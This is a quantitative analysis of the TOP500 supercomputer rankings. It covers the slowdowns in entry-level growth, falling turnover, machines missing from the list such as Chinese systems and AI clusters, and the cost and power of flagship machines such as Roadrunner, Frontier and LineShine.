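Before 2008, the machines sped up faster than their chips. Strohmaier and colleagues suspected that buyers were putting more processors into each machine. To test this, they counted the sockets, the slots that each hold one processor, in only the new machines on each list, so that older ones would not blur the trend. They also left out machines with vector processors, accelerators and other special chips, because one such chip can do the work of many ordinary ones. The number of sockets measures a machine's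 size better than the number of cores, the units that carry out instructions, because one processor can contain many cores.

| Yearly growth factor | Until 2008 | After 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Sockets per new machine | 1.29 | 1.07 |
| Linpack speed per socket | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| The two multiplied | 1.87 | 1.55 |
| Measured growth of the entry level | 1.91 | 1.55 |

Speed per socket grew at a constant rate. Individual cores stopped getting much faster in the second half of the 2000s, but manufacturers made up for it by putting more of them on each chip. Growth in the number of sockets per machine, however, fell from 29% a year to 7%. Over eleven years, the earlier rate multiplies the number of sockets by 16, while the later rate only doubles it. On a logarithmic scale, this drop accounts for about nine-tenths of the slowdown in the entry level. Strohmaier and colleagues concluded that supercomputers,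 which had become a thousand times as fast every eleven years, would become only about a hundred times as fast in the next eleven. At the growth rate of the past six years, a thousandfold gain at the entry level would take 54 years.

The match at 1.55 is more exact than the data can support. The socket counts are averages over all new machines in the sample, which a few very large machines can dominate, whereas the entry level is the speed of one small machine. But the slowdown in socket growth is too large for this difference to explain, and it is the best available evidence that the first break came from the size of the machines.

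The same method would work less well now because the sample leaves out machines with accelerators, which made up 58% of the list in November 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Strohmaier's later slides cover the age, turnover and concentration of the machines but don't give a new count of sockets. One later figure suggests that size was still stagnating when the second slowdown began. The average number of cores per machine rose less than 0.1% between June and November 2020, from 145,363 to 145,465, according to TOP500.

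### The end of Dennard scaling

By 2019, Strohmaier believed that buyers had stopped enlarging their machines because Dennard scaling had ended. Dennard scaling describes how shrinking transistors affects their speed and power consumption, whereas Moore's law describes how many fit on a chip. According to *CPU Trends* (Misawa, 2024), making a transistor smaller by a factor of K in each direction reduces its area and power consumption by a factor of K^2 and raises its maximum frequency by a factor of K. With K = 1.4, a chip of the same size holds twice as many transistors, each runs 40% faster, and the chip uses no more power than before.

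This stopped working between about 2005 and 2007. According to The Next Platform (2019), transistors had become so small that leaking current overheated the chips, and manufacturers could no longer raise clock speeds without using more power. Few processors now run much above 3.5 gigahertz. Adding cores is a less reliable way to speed up a program than raising the clock speed. Going from 2 to 4 gigahertz doubles a program's speed, but going from two cores to four does so only if the program can divide nearly all of its work between them.

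Strohmaier argued that this affected the bottom of the list first because many of the machines there belong to companies, which watch how much performance they get for their money. Some companies put off buying when new machines offered too little improvement, and others bought smaller ones, whereas government-funded centres had fairly stable yearly budgets and could save for an extra year or two to buy a proportionally larger machine. This difference would explain why the combined speed of all 500 machines, most of which comes from the largest, kept to its old trend until June 2013, five years after the date Strohmaier gives for the break at the bottom. It would also explain why the list became more top-heavy in between.

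Strohmaier's explanation fits awkwardly with his earlier result. If speed per socket kept growing by a factor of 1.45 a year, it is not obvious why companies would have been disappointed with new processors. The most likely reason is that Linpack makes unusually good use of many cores. In November 2008, when quad-core processors were spreading rapidly through the list, TOP500 attributed an above-average rise in speeds to the benchmark's suitability for them. A company whose software was harder to divide among cores would have gained less than the ranking suggested. Strohmaier's argument depends on this being true of many commercial buyers, but neither the 2015 paper nor the coverage of his 2019 talk includes measurements of their software.

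Dennard scaling can't explain the second slowdown, since it had ended more than a decade earlier. Strohmaier predicted another slowdown once Moore's law ran out, and expected it to affect the whole list at once. But faster hardware was available well after 2019. ServeTheHome's *November 2023 Top500 New Systems Analysis* (2023) points out that anyone with ten or more of Nvidia's H100 servers, each containing eight AI chips, could have made that month's list. It also notes that the H100 improved on its predecessor much less in 64-bit arithmetic than in AI work. That would slow growth on the Linpack test somewhat, but ten servers could still beat the entry level, so it was not at the limit of what chips can do.

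### Fewer newcomers

The entry level rises when faster new machines push the slowest ones off the list. TOP500 has often reported where the last machine on a new list stood, or would have stood, on the previous list. Subtracting that position from 500 gives the number of places at the bottom of the previous list that fell below the new entry level.

| List | Position of the last machine on the previous list | Places cut off | Rise in the entry level since the previous list |
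|---|---|---|---|
| November 2008 | 267 | 233 | 40% |
| June 2009 | 274 | 226 | 35% |
| November 2019 | 400 | 100 | 12% |
| June 2026 | 476 | 24 | 3.6% |

The November 2019 position comes from The Next Platform's *The Calm Before The Exascale Storm* and the others from TOP500. On all four lists, each place accounted for a rise of between 0.11% and 0.15% in the entry level. The machines near the bottom were therefore spaced about as closely in 2026 as in 2008, and the entry level rose more slowly because newcomers pushed out about a tenth as many machines. In November 2026, however, the entry level rose by 7%, even though the 27 new machines can have pushed out no more than 27 old ones. Either the slowest machines were more widely spaced than usual or some owners upgraded theirs.

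Until 2012, each list had an average of about 190 new machines, according to Strohmaier and colleagues. TOP500 recorded the highest turnover in June 2008. Newcomers still made up more than a quarter of each list in 2018, ServeTheHome found, but the June 2020 list had 51, according to Strohmaier's *Highlights of the 55th TOP500 List* (2020). Many people in the industry blamed the pandemic for the decline, but turnover did not recover afterward. ServeTheHome counted about 40 new machines on each list of 2022, then 44 and 48 on the two lists of 2023. The Next Platform counted 45 in November 2025. The November 2026 list had 27, which TOP500 said broke the record low "by a wide margin".

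If turnover is steady, the average time a machine spends on the list is 500 divided by the number of new machines per list, times six months. With 190 new machines per list, this is 16 months. With 51 it is nearly five years, and with 27 it is more than nine years. Like the 52-year lag, the nine-year figure describes current conditions and is not a forecast.

This calculation may also resolve a disagreement about the machines' average age. Strohmaier and colleagues wrote in 2015 that it had been 1.26 years (15 months). Strohmaier's slides give 7.6 months, and The Next Platform reports that the average had doubled to more than 15 months by 2013. A machine that stays on the list for 15 months is on average about half that age when the compilers count it. So the 1.26 years is probably the average length of stay, and the 7.6 months is probably the average age.

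Strohmaier's 2018 slides link the slowdown to owners using their machines about twice as long. The ages of listed machines can't establish this on their own, because the average age would rise with fewer newcomers even if owners kept their machines no longer than before. When 190 newcomers arrived every six months, a small machine dropped off the list after little more than a year, even if its owner ran it for five. With few newcomers, the same machine stays on the list for most of its working life. Showing that owners keep their machines longer would require shutdown dates, including those of machines that had already left the list.

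### What the list cannot show about budgets

Other explanations for the slowdowns are financial. The recession that began in late 2007 can't fully explain the slow growth, which continued for a decade, long after most economies had recovered. Many people blamed the recession when the entry level first fell behind its trend, and the dates don't rule it out as a cause, particularly if the break came in mid-2009, after the financial crash of September 2008.

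Dongarra proposed a similar but longer-lasting cause. In a 2015 interview with The Next Platform, he attributed the low turnover to cutbacks and austerity, especially in Europe and the United States, and said he did not think computing centres were waiting for new designs. Austerity fits the 2013 slowdown in the growth of the list's combined speed better than the earlier slowdown at the bottom. Cuts in public spending should have affected national laboratories at least as soon as companies, but the largest machines stayed on trend for years after the smallest had fallen behind.

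The Next Platform suggested in November 2019 that universities, companies and smaller countries were putting off purchases until the first exaflop/s machines had shown which designs worked. If so, turnover should have recovered after Frontier's debut in June 2022, but it stayed at around 45 new machines per list, and the entry level kept growing by about 12% a year.

The list contains no prices, so it can't show how much of this was due to money. Strohmaier and colleagues report that people often ask them to add costs, but say they would first need a consistent and precise definition of what to collect. The number of sockets in a machine is the buyer's budget divided by the full cost per socket, including a share of the memory, the network and the building. Growth of 7% a year in sockets could mean that budgets were flat while the cost per socket fell by about 7% a year, which would suggest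 that buyers had lost interest in larger machines. It could equally mean that budgets grew by 15% a year while the cost per socket rose by about 7%, in which case buyers were paying much more for slightly larger machines.

Low turnover is just as hard to interpret, because a centre can add new machines to the list less often without cutting its spending. If it sets aside the same amount every year and replaces its machine every four years instead of every three, it can spend a third more each time.

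The mix of buyers may also have changed. In June 2020, Strohmaier compared the 100 fastest company-owned machines with the 100 fastest at universities and research centres. China had 78% of the company machines and 12% or less of the others. If Strohmaier is right that companies own most of the machines near the bottom, the entry level depended heavily on whether Chinese companies kept submitting results.

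## Machines missing from the list

The entry level can rise slowly because organisations are buying slower machines than the old trend implied, or because owners have stopped reporting fast ones. Every unreported machine faster than the one in 500th place keeps a slower machine on the list. The published entry level is then too low, and the lags calculated from it are too long. Most of the missing machines probably belong to Chinese organisations and American AI companies.

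### Who does not report

CDRinfo counted 227 machines in China on the November 2019 list. Data Center Dynamics gives 134 for 2023. Qazinform's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine tops latest TOP500 global ranking* (2026) gives 18 for November 2026, when the United States had 163. Tom's Hardware says that China stopped submitting its fastest machines around 2021, while The Express Tribune (2026) dates the halt to 2023. Both may be right if China kept submitting smaller machines for another two years.

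Tom's Hardware and the South China Morning Post both link China's withdrawal from the list to American trade restrictions. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese researchers told Dongarra they were not permitted to submit results. A Chinese scientist told the South China Morning Post that the reason was the worsening relationship with the United States.

Two of the missing machines, OceanLight and Tianhe-3, became known through papers written for the Gordon Bell Prize. Data Center Dynamics reports estimates of 1.05 exaflop/s for OceanLight and 1.3 for Tianhe-3. If OceanLight ran at that speed in 2021, it was more than twice as fast as Fugaku, the official leader, and passed an exaflop/s a year before Frontier. Chik's *No sign of China’s new supercomputers among world’s Top500* quotes Dongarra as saying that such gaps "alter the historical information that the list conveys".

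The two machines missing from the top of the list change the history of first place much more than that of 500th place. Adding them would move the cutoff by two places and raise the entry level by about 0.5%, given the spacing near the bottom of the June 2026 list. The roughly 200 smaller Chinese machines that have disappeared from the list since 2019 affect the entry level far more.

China has started to report a few machines again. *TOP500*, an article in the Ukrainian magazine Компьютерное Обозрение, repeats press reports that LineShine's developers could submit it without extra approval because the state had not funded it, and that other Chinese machines, possibly faster ones, remain unlisted. In November 2026 the list gained a China Telecom cloud system with Chinese processors and accelerators, according to ServerNews (2026).

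Microsoft is a partial exception among the big AI companies, because its Eagle machine entered the list in November 2023 at 561.2 petaflop/s. Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, later said the test had used 14,400 Nvidia H100 chips, "just a fraction" of the planned machine. He also claimed in 2024 that Microsoft was installing the equivalent of five Eagles every month, Data Center Dynamics reports. At that pace, Microsoft would have installed as much Linpack speed as the whole June 2026 list in less than seven months. But TOP500's *Microsoft Azure* page still lists only Eagle, with its original score. The June 2025 list also lacked the machines used by xAI and OpenAI, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD supercomputers take gold and silver in latest Top500*.

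These companies are probably put off less by the test's running time than by its use of 64-bit arithmetic, which makes the score a poor guide to how fast they can train an AI model. Eagle's run took 1,950 seconds, a little over half an hour, according to Glenn Lockwood's notes, although preparing and tuning such a run takes longer.

The full June 2026 list (Meuer, Strohmaier and colleagues, 2026) includes machines from smaller AI providers, such as SoftBank in Japan, Nebius in the Netherlands, Yotta in India and Cassava in South Africa. But it misses most of the AI industry's largest machines.

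Some scientific centres also decline to submit results. The Next Platform names the National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois as one, and points out that centres may run Linpack to check a new machine without sending in the result.

### Copies in the lower ranks

The list also had the opposite problem in the 2010s, when manufacturers entered batches of near-identical machines that they had sold to internet and telecommunications companies, many of them in China. The compilers count identical machines separately, so one standard design could take up dozens of places. The practice continues on a small scale. SoftBank's CHIE-3 and CHIE-2, which took 28th and 30th place in June 2026, have the same chips, number of cores and theoretical peak.

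The totals for November 2019 are consistent with this, but we can't tell from them how many machines were copies. The United States had about half as many machines as China, but they were much larger on average and supplied 37.8% of the list's combined speed, according to CDRinfo.

Copies push slower machines off the bottom of the list, which raises the entry level and makes the lags look shorter. As an extreme correction, suppose that slower machines from elsewhere replaced all 227 Chinese machines on the November 2019 list. Near the bottom of that list, speed fell by about 0.11% per place. If it kept falling at that rate below 500th place, the entry level would drop by 23%, from 1.142 to about 0.88 petaflop/s. With the same cut on later lists, the 500th machine would have matched Roadrunner around the winter of 2020–21, making Roadrunner's lag between twelve and a half and thirteen years,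 compared with the measured 11.4.

The copies can't explain why the six-to-eight-year rule failed, since removing them makes the failure worse. They may explain part of the sharp slowdown after 2019, because the entry level started from an inflated value.

### Fewer purchases or unlisted purchases

The compilers attribute the record-low number of new machines in November 2026 to growth moving to "AI factories", which are very large clusters of AI chips. ITPro also quotes them describing a shift "from capability systems to capacity systems". A capability system is built to run one enormous problem on the whole machine, while a capacity system handles many smaller jobs at once.

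This explanation could mean that universities, laboratories and ordinary companies are buying fewer machines because the largest cloud companies are taking the components. In that case, the entry level would be slow because these organisations lack faster machines, not because they fail to report them to the TOP500.

It could also mean that buyers are still installing fast machines but not listing them. Tom's Hardware suggests this when it writes that the vast majority of new hardware apparently never reaches the ranking. If so, the entry level would understate how many fast machines exist, and the true lag would be shorter than the published one.

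Some of the missing machines were probably never bought and others were probably bought but not reported, and the list can't show which. Neither explains how the second slowdown began, because the entry level was already growing by only 22% a year between June 2019 and June 2021, before the AI boom took off. The diversion of hardware to AI better explains why growth did not recover afterwards. According to The Next Platform, lists also have few new machines when scientific centres are at low points in their funding and upgrade cycles.

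### How many missing machines it would take

The number of unlisted machines needed to change a lag can be calculated from the June 2026 list. If 222 listed machines are at least as fast as a former leader, then 278 unlisted machines that are also at least that fast would bring the total to 500, and the 500th machine would match or beat that leader. The table gives numbers calculated this way from the published speeds. It does not estimate how many unlisted machines exist.

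| Former leader | Rmax (Pflop/s) | Listed machines at least as fast, June 2026 | Unlisted machines needed | Lag if matched in June 2026 (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K computer | 8.16 | 222 | 278 | 15 |
| Sequoia | 16.32 | about 134 | about 366 | 14 |
| Sunway TaihuLight | 93.01 | 27 | 473 | 10 |
| Summit | 122.3 | 22 | 478 | 8 |

(Sequoia's count is an interpolation between the machines in 116th and 192nd place.)

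Restoring an eight-year lag would take 478 unlisted machines faster than Summit. The list has only 22 machines that fast, so owners would have to have left nearly 22 unreported for every one they reported.

The K computer needs a much smaller correction. China has 209 fewer machines on the list than in November 2019. If it had kept those places, all with machines faster than the one now in 291st place, that machine would be 500th. Its speed is about 5.3 petaflop/s, twice the published entry level but well short of the K computer's.

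Adding the largest AI sites would make less difference. According to ITPro, the research organisation Epoch AI tracks 96 of them. If each counted as one machine and none was already listed, the machine in 404th place, at about 3.4 petaflop/s, would drop to 500th.

Together, however, these two groups contain 305 machines, more than the 278 needed. If all of them were on the list, the entry level would be about 9.6 petaflop/s, and the 500th machine would already have matched the K computer. This assumption is generous, though not absurd. Most of the Chinese machines would have to be more than three times as fast as the actual entry level, and China's machines used to be relatively small. The world's 500th-fastest machine may therefore already match the K computer, although the 500th machine on the list is still slower.

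### Enough chips, but in how many machines?

Another way to judge the test is to ask whether enough hardware exists to build the missing machines. Eagle can be used to estimate the Linpack speed per H100, and its chip count can be checked against the list. Each of its 1,800 servers has 96 ordinary processor cores and eight H100s, and the list's compilers count an H100 as 132 cores. The total is 2,073,600 cores, exactly the number on the list. Dividing Eagle's Linpack speed by its 14,400 H100s gives 39 teraflop/s each.

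At that rate, about 210 H100s would match the K computer, so 278 such machines would need about 58,000. Russinovich's five Eagles a month would come to 72,000 H100s. Matching Summit would take about 3,140 H100s, so 478 such machines would need 1.5 million.

ITPro reports an Epoch AI figure of 15.8 million H100-equivalents for the largest known AI data centres in November 2026. An H100-equivalent is the AI computing capacity of one H100, whatever chips supply it. Tom's Hardware cites Epoch AI for a world total of more than 15 million, so the two outlets may be describing the same number differently. The K computer test requires 0.4% of the 15.8 million H100-equivalents, and the Summit test requires 9.5%.

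There is plenty of hardware, but it is hard to decide what counts as a machine. The 96 sites average about 165,000 H100-equivalents, enough for about 50 machines as fast as Summit at each site. If the owners divided up their sites and submitted every piece, they could fill the list several times over. The TOP500 already accepts entries for part of a larger system, such as Eagle.

Such a list would mislead readers about how widely a speed is available. If Microsoft divided one large cluster into 278 parts, each as fast as the K computer, the rank lag would fall sharply, but the number of organisations with that much computing power would not change. Counting each owner once is a better way to judge exclusivity, and the AI companies could then fill few of the 478 places.

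### Why AI chips convert badly

H100-equivalents measure speed on low-precision AI work, not FP64 speed, and the ratio between the two varies widely. According to TOP500, SoftBank's CHIE-4, which uses Nvidia's B200 chips, runs 24.4 times as fast on the mixed-precision benchmark as on Linpack, compared with 3.6 times for LineShine. Tom's Hardware attributes LineShine's small gain mainly to its lack of accelerators. LineShine is 16 times as fast as CHIE-4 on Linpack but only 2.4 times as fast on the mixed-precision benchmark.

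Newer AI chips are not always faster in FP64. The table gives the Linpack speed per chip for five machines. An asterisk marks a chip count calculated from the core count on the list, using 132 cores for an H200 and 148 for a B200. The same method gives the right chip count for Eagle. The figures for Lux, a machine at Oak Ridge with AMD chips, come from Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026) and The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500* (2026).

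| Machine | Chip | Number of chips | Linpack speed per chip (Tflop/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eagle (Microsoft) | Nvidia H100 | 14,400 | 39 |
| ISEG2 (Nebius) | Nvidia H200 | 4,992* | 41 |
| Maximus-02 (Core42) | Nvidia H200 | 5,120* | 30 |
| CHIE-4 (SoftBank) | Nvidia B200 | 4,088* | 33 |
| Lux (Oak Ridge) | AMD MI355X | just over 4,000 | about 55 |

The B200 is newer than the H100, but in CHIE-4 it is 15% slower on Linpack. AMD's MI355X is much faster than either, though it too favours low precision. Lux, which uses the MI355X, has a theoretical peak of 317 petaflop/s in FP64 and 20 exaflop/s, 63 times as much, in 8-bit arithmetic. The results of the two H200 machines differ by a third, so networks, software and tuning also affect performance.

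The combined Linpack speed of 15.8 million H100-equivalents is therefore unknown, because a chip that does the AI work of several H100s counts as several H100-equivalents even if it is slower than one H100 in FP64. But even if each H100-equivalent supplied only a tenth of an H100's Linpack speed, the Summit test would require 15 million of them, still just within the total.

Claims about first place call for the same caution. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation told The Express Tribune that LineShine would not make the top five if the largest cloud companies submitted their machines. At Eagle's speed per H100, matching LineShine would take about 56,000 H100s. ITPro gives a combined 2.1 million H100-equivalents for the two largest sites, SpaceX's Colossus 2 and OpenAI's Stargate Abilene, so Goodrich is probably right that the companies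 have enough hardware. But no listed machine has run Linpack on close to that many AI chips, and a cluster built for AI might lose much of its speed on such a large run.

### Which lags hold up

The six-to-eight-year rule would have failed even if no machines were missing from the list. The lags for Roadrunner and the last two BlueGene/L speeds were all ten years or more, and all three had ended by November 2019, before China withdrew and the AI boom began. Chinese companies were then filling the lower ranks, which if anything made these lags too short. For the same reason, missing machines do not explain the slowdown that began around 2008.

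Tianhe-1A's lag of 15 years is less certain because much of it came after 2019. If the 209 Chinese machines were restored on the generous assumption above, the entry level would have grown by about 27% a year from June 2019 to June 2026, rather than the published 15%. At that pace it would have reached Tianhe-1A's speed in mid-2023, a lag of about twelve and a half years, which is still much longer than eight.

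Restoring those machines would also explain only about a third of the second slowdown, since the entry level had grown by 51% a year in the decade before June 2019. Unlisted AI machines could explain more of it, but how much depends on how their owners divide them up. The K computer's lag of more than 15.4 years is the measured lag most sensitive to missing machines, because adding a few hundred unlisted ones would be enough to end it. The 52-year lag calculated for LineShine is even less reliable, because it depends on recent growth, which missing machines may have affected.

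## What flagship supercomputers cost, and what the same speed costs later

Machines missing from the list distort the rank lag, but they do not change what a given speed costs. Roadrunner cost about 100 million dollars in 2008. By late 2025, a computing centre in Toulouse had a machine three times as fast, for which public bodies had provided less than 7 million dollars. A buyer with 10 million dollars could probably first afford Roadrunner's speed nine to eleven years after its debut, slightly before the 500th machine matched it. This price lag has also grown for later top-ranked machines, but only about half as much as the rank lag.

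### Published prices

Flagship supercomputer prices don't all cover the same things. The Next Platform (2015) tried to compile four decades of these prices and admitted that much of its data was fuzzy. For example, the makers of Summit and Aurora had hinted that both machines could grow well beyond their announced speeds, but outsiders could not tell whether the contract prices included the upgrades.

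The table gives prices for three former leaders and for several machines of the same class, some of them still on order.

| Machine | Published sum | What the sum covers |
|---|---|---|
| BlueGene/L and ASCI Purple | $290 million | One contract for two machines |
| Roadrunner (2008) | $100 million | Not broken down |
| Frontier (2022) | $200 million | Computing hardware |
| Aurora (2023) | $500 million, less a $300 million write-off | The supply contract |
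| JUPITER | €500 million ($545 million) | Projected cost of building it and running it for six years |
| Exascale machine planned for Shenzhen | 3 billion yuan ($471 million) | An early estimate of the investment |
| LUMI-AI (due 2027) | €387.8 million ($449 million) | The system on order |
| Alice Recoque (planned) | €554 million ($639 million) | Overall cost over five years of operation |
| Discovery (due 2027 or 2028) | about $500 million | A tender |

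Roadrunner's price comes from Google's *Roadrunner*, a search summary that repeats Wikipedia, so it deserves some caution. The summary also gives the price as $142 million in 2023 dollars, which implies average inflation of 2.4% a year.

BlueGene/L has no separate price because it shared a $290 million contract with ASCI Purple. The Next Platform's *HPC Provides Big Bang, But Needs Big Bucks, Too* divided that contract "along the lines that make sense to us". If the $290 million is in 2005 dollars, the same inflation rate makes it about $440 million in 2023 dollars. The more expensive machine must then have cost at least $220 million, 50% more than Roadrunner, but it may have been ASCI Purple, which never led the list.

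The figure for Frontier comes from a series on computing hardware by Epoch AI, which describes it as a reported cost. It is probably far below the project's full price. Aurora's contract was worth two and a half times as much, although Aurora is slower and arrived a year later.

Aurora was due in 2018 at 180 petaflop/s, then in 2021 at one exaflop/s, and arrived in 2023 with a theoretical peak of nearly two exaflop/s. Intel wrote off 300 million dollars because of the delays, according to The Next Platform's *Driving HPC Performance Up Is Easier Than Keeping The Spending Constant*, and the price fell substantially. If the whole write-off went to the buyer, Argonne National Laboratory paid about 200 million dollars, which would be a poor measure of what such a machine cost to make.

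The European totals include running costs. Data Center Knowledge's *The Race for Exascale* projects JUPITER's cost over six years, and Eviden, which is building Alice Recoque in France, gives that machine's cost over five. Electricity is only part of the running cost, but it can be estimated. JUPITER draws 15.8 megawatts on the Linpack test, so at an assumed ten cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity would cost at most about 83 million dollars over six years, or 15% of the total. Even at twice that rate, most of the money would go to things other than power.

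LineShine's price is the hardest to establish. *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) describes the machine in detail but gives no price. The 3 billion yuan in the table is an early figure from Unlock Blockchain, which relays a China Daily report from when TaihuLight was still the world's fastest machine. The Shenzhen centre was then planning a machine ten times as fast as TaihuLight. LineShine is nearly 24 times as fast, so the plan must have changed.

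The total cost of the LineShine project would also include a custom processor and a new site. Shenzhen Municipal Government's *建设工程规划许可证* (2023), the building permit for the centre's expansion, covers 116,815 square metres of floor space. According to Dongarra, LineShine's cabinets take up 333 square metres, less than 0.3% of that. In *A Deep Dive On China’s “LineShine” All-CPU, Exaflops-Class Supercomputer* (2026), Timothy Prickett Morgan, an editor of The Next Platform, calls China's two earlier exascale machines expensive. He gives no figures and bases this partly on their older chips, their heat and the space they occupy.

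### Whether flagships are getting dearer

Exascale machines cost more than Roadrunner, but how much more depends heavily on what is counted. In 2023 dollars, Aurora's original contract was worth about 3.5 times as much as Roadrunner. The ratio falls to about 1.4 if Aurora's write-off is deducted, or if Epoch AI's hardware figure for Frontier is used instead.

The prices look more like a single jump between the petaflop/s and exaflop/s generations than a steady climb. The early Shenzhen estimate, Aurora's contract, the JUPITER projection and the Discovery tender all lie between 470 and 545 million dollars, although they come from three continents and cover different things. Discovery will follow Aurora by four or five years at about the same nominal price, or slightly less after inflation. The evidence for lower prices before the jump is thin and comes mainly from Roadrunner, which the BlueGene/L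 contract suggests may have been cheap for its time.

Discovery is the successor to Frontier at Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL). Heise's *Supercomputers: HPE Discovery to follow Top500 runner-up Frontier in 2027* reports that HPE won the tender and that the machine, which will use AMD processors and accelerators, is expected to start work in late 2027 or early 2028. ORNL says it will start in 2028.

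AMD (2025) gives a larger figure, describing Discovery and the smaller Lux together as a billion-dollar investment of private and public money. Subtracting the tender figure from this sum would not give a price for Lux, because Oak Ridge is buying Discovery under what Electronics360 calls the older, more traditional procurement model, whereas Lux is a joint project with AMD, Oracle and HPE.

Europe's next machines are in the same price range. Alice Recoque will cost the equivalent of 639 million dollars, according to ITPro's *France is getting its first exascale supercomputer*. Eviden expects it to have fifty times the computing capacity of the system it replaces and to use five times the electrical power. LUMI-AI, which will go to Kajaani in Finland, costs less, at 388 million euros. The European Union's supercomputing body and a group of six countries are each paying half, according to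 The Next Web's *Europe has ordered a €388M AI supercomputer from its own state-owned champion*.

The largest private machines cost far more than any of these government ones. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus, the AI cluster of Elon Musk's company xAI, had more than $7 billion worth of hardware by June 2025, about 14 times the price of Discovery. The claim that the leading supercomputers keep getting more expensive is therefore true if AI clusters count as supercomputers, but doubtful if only machines at the top of the TOP500 count.

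### Power

Power figures are easier to find than prices and show more clearly that flagships have grown. The table combines the list's latest speed and power figures with older ones from Meuer and, for TaihuLight, Dongarra.

| Number one | First led | Linpack speed (Pflop/s) | Power (MW) | Gflop/s per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlueGene/L, final | 2007 | 0.478 | 2.33 | 0.21 |
| Roadrunner | 2008 | 1.026 | 2.35 | 0.44 |
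| Sunway TaihuLight | 2016 | 93.0 | 15.3 | 6.1 |
| Fugaku | 2020 | 442 | 29.9 | 14.8 |
| Frontier | 2022 | 1,353 | 24.6 | 55.0 |
| El Capitan | 2024 | 1,809 | 29.7 | 60.9 |
| LineShine | 2026 | 2,198 | 42.2 | 52.1 |

LineShine is about 2,140 times as fast as Roadrunner, the flagship of 2008. Most of the gain comes from better technology, which gives LineShine about 119 times as much speed per watt. But LineShine also draws 18 times as much power, enough for a small town.

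The rise in power use has been uneven. Fugaku drew almost twice as much power as TaihuLight, but the two American leaders that followed drew no more than Fugaku despite being three or four times as fast. LineShine broke that pattern and drew more, because it is both faster and less efficient than El Capitan.

Which of the two machines is more efficient depends on what is measured. Dongarra puts El Capitan's power use at 36 megawatts, compared with 29.7 on the list, and LineShine's at 42. By his figures, El Capitan's efficiency drops to about 50 gigaflop/s per watt, slightly below LineShine's.

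At the same assumed ten cents per kilowatt-hour, LineShine would use up to $37 million of electricity a year and El Capitan $26 million. Roadrunner would have used about $2 million. If El Capitan cost roughly $500 million, running it at full power for five years would add about a quarter to that cost.

### Roadrunner's speed in Toulouse

KAIROS belongs to CALMIP, a computing centre for universities and research institutes in the Toulouse area. It entered the list in November 2025 and ranked 445th in June 2026, with a Linpack speed of 3.05 petaflop/s. It also leads the Green500, the TOP500's companion ranking by speed per watt.

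Roadrunner took up 296 racks and 560 square metres. According to CALMIP's *KAIROS*, the ranked part of the Toulouse machine has 16 servers, each with four of Nvidia's GH200 modules, which combine an ordinary processor with an AI chip. Each module contributes 47.6 teraflop/s to the Linpack result, so 22 modules, which fit in six servers, would match Roadrunner.

The ranked part of KAIROS draws 46 kilowatts, or about 15 kilowatts per petaflop/s. Roadrunner needed 2,290 kilowatts per petaflop/s, 151 times as much. This comparison uses the run that determined KAIROS's place on the TOP500, in which it achieved 66 gigaflop/s per watt. KAIROS topped the Green500 with 73.3 gigaflop/s per watt in a separate run tuned to save power. In that run, according to its TOP500 entry, it reached only 2.45 petaflop/s but drew 33.5 kilowatts.

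The 46-kilowatt figure leaves out much of the machine. CALMIP also bought 102 servers with ordinary Intel processors, which it did not enter in the ranking, and the whole system draws 186 kilowatts when running Linpack. Even if the ranked speed is divided by all 186 kilowatts, KAIROS is about 38 times as efficient as Roadrunner.

The cost of Kairos is less certain than its power. CNRS's *Le nouveau supercalculateur Kairos accélère la recherche à Toulouse* (2026) puts the public funding at 5.75 million euros, nearly half of it from the French state and most of the rest from the region and the city. This is about 6.7 million dollars at the exchange rate in The Next Web's report on LUMI-AI. The contract price may be different, since other money may have gone into the machine.

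However, besides the 16 ranked servers, the system includes the Intel servers, a fast network, 2.3 petabytes of temporary storage and five years of maintenance. If the funding covered everything, attributing all of it to the ranked servers overstates the price of the speed, perhaps by a factor of two.

### The falling cost of a petaflop/s

Dividing each price by the Linpack speed gives the cost per petaflop/s.

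| Machine | Year | Cost per Pflop/s | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roadrunner | 2008 | $97 million | Price of the machine |
| Frontier | 2022 | $0.18 million | Hardware only, at its debut speed |
| Aurora | 2023 | $0.49 million | Original contract |
| Aurora | 2023 | $0.20 million | After the full write-off |
| JUPITER | 2025 | $0.55 million | Includes six years of operation |
| KAIROS | 2025 | $2.2 million | All funding charged to the ranked part |

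The cost of a given speed fell 45-fold in the 17 years from Roadrunner to KAIROS, halving about every three years. Speed per dollar therefore grew by 24% a year, or by 29% if only half of KAIROS's funding went on the ranked part.

Costs used to fall much faster. The Cray-2, which Meuer and Gietl priced at roughly 22 million dollars, ran at about a gigaflop/s in 1986. By 2008, a gigaflop/s in Roadrunner cost about 97 dollars. Speed per dollar grew by about 75% a year over those 22 years, and the cost of a given speed halved every 15 months. The fall in costs has since slowed, as has growth at the bottom of the list. The entry level would therefore have risen somewhat more slowly even if every buyer had kept spending as before.

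KAIROS costs at least four times as much per petaflop/s as Aurora or JUPITER. Some of that difference comes from the Intel servers, storage and maintenance, and large buyers probably also get better terms. Between two flagships, Roadrunner and Aurora as originally contracted, speed per dollar grew 42% a year. The KAIROS figure is more relevant to the lag for ordinary buyers, because a university ordering 16 servers can't get a national laboratory's price per chip.

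At KAIROS's rate, a new machine with Roadrunner's speed costs about 2.2 million dollars, hardly more than a year of electricity for the original.

### Price lags for three leaders

Suppose that a speed costs P when a leader first reaches it, and that speed per dollar grows by a factor d each year. The price falls to a small sum S after

price lag = ln(P/S) / ln(d)

years. The form is the same as for the rank lag, with money in place of places on the list. For Roadrunner, P is 100 million dollars. With S set at 10 million and d at 1.24, the lag is 2.30/0.218, or 10.6 years.

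Applying this to Tianhe-1A and the K computer requires estimating what their speeds would have cost at Roadrunner's price per unit of speed, adjusted for the fall in prices between its debut and theirs. For the K computer, the estimate is about 410 million dollars, which may be very different from what Japan spent on the machine.

| Former leader | Price lag to $10 million, all KAIROS funding counted (years) | Price lag to $10 million, half counted (years) | Rank lag (years) |
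|---|---|---|---|
| Roadrunner | 10.6 | 8.9 | 11.4 |
| Tianhe-1A | 12.4 | 10.1 | 15.0 |
| K computer | 17.1 | 14.0 | over 15 |

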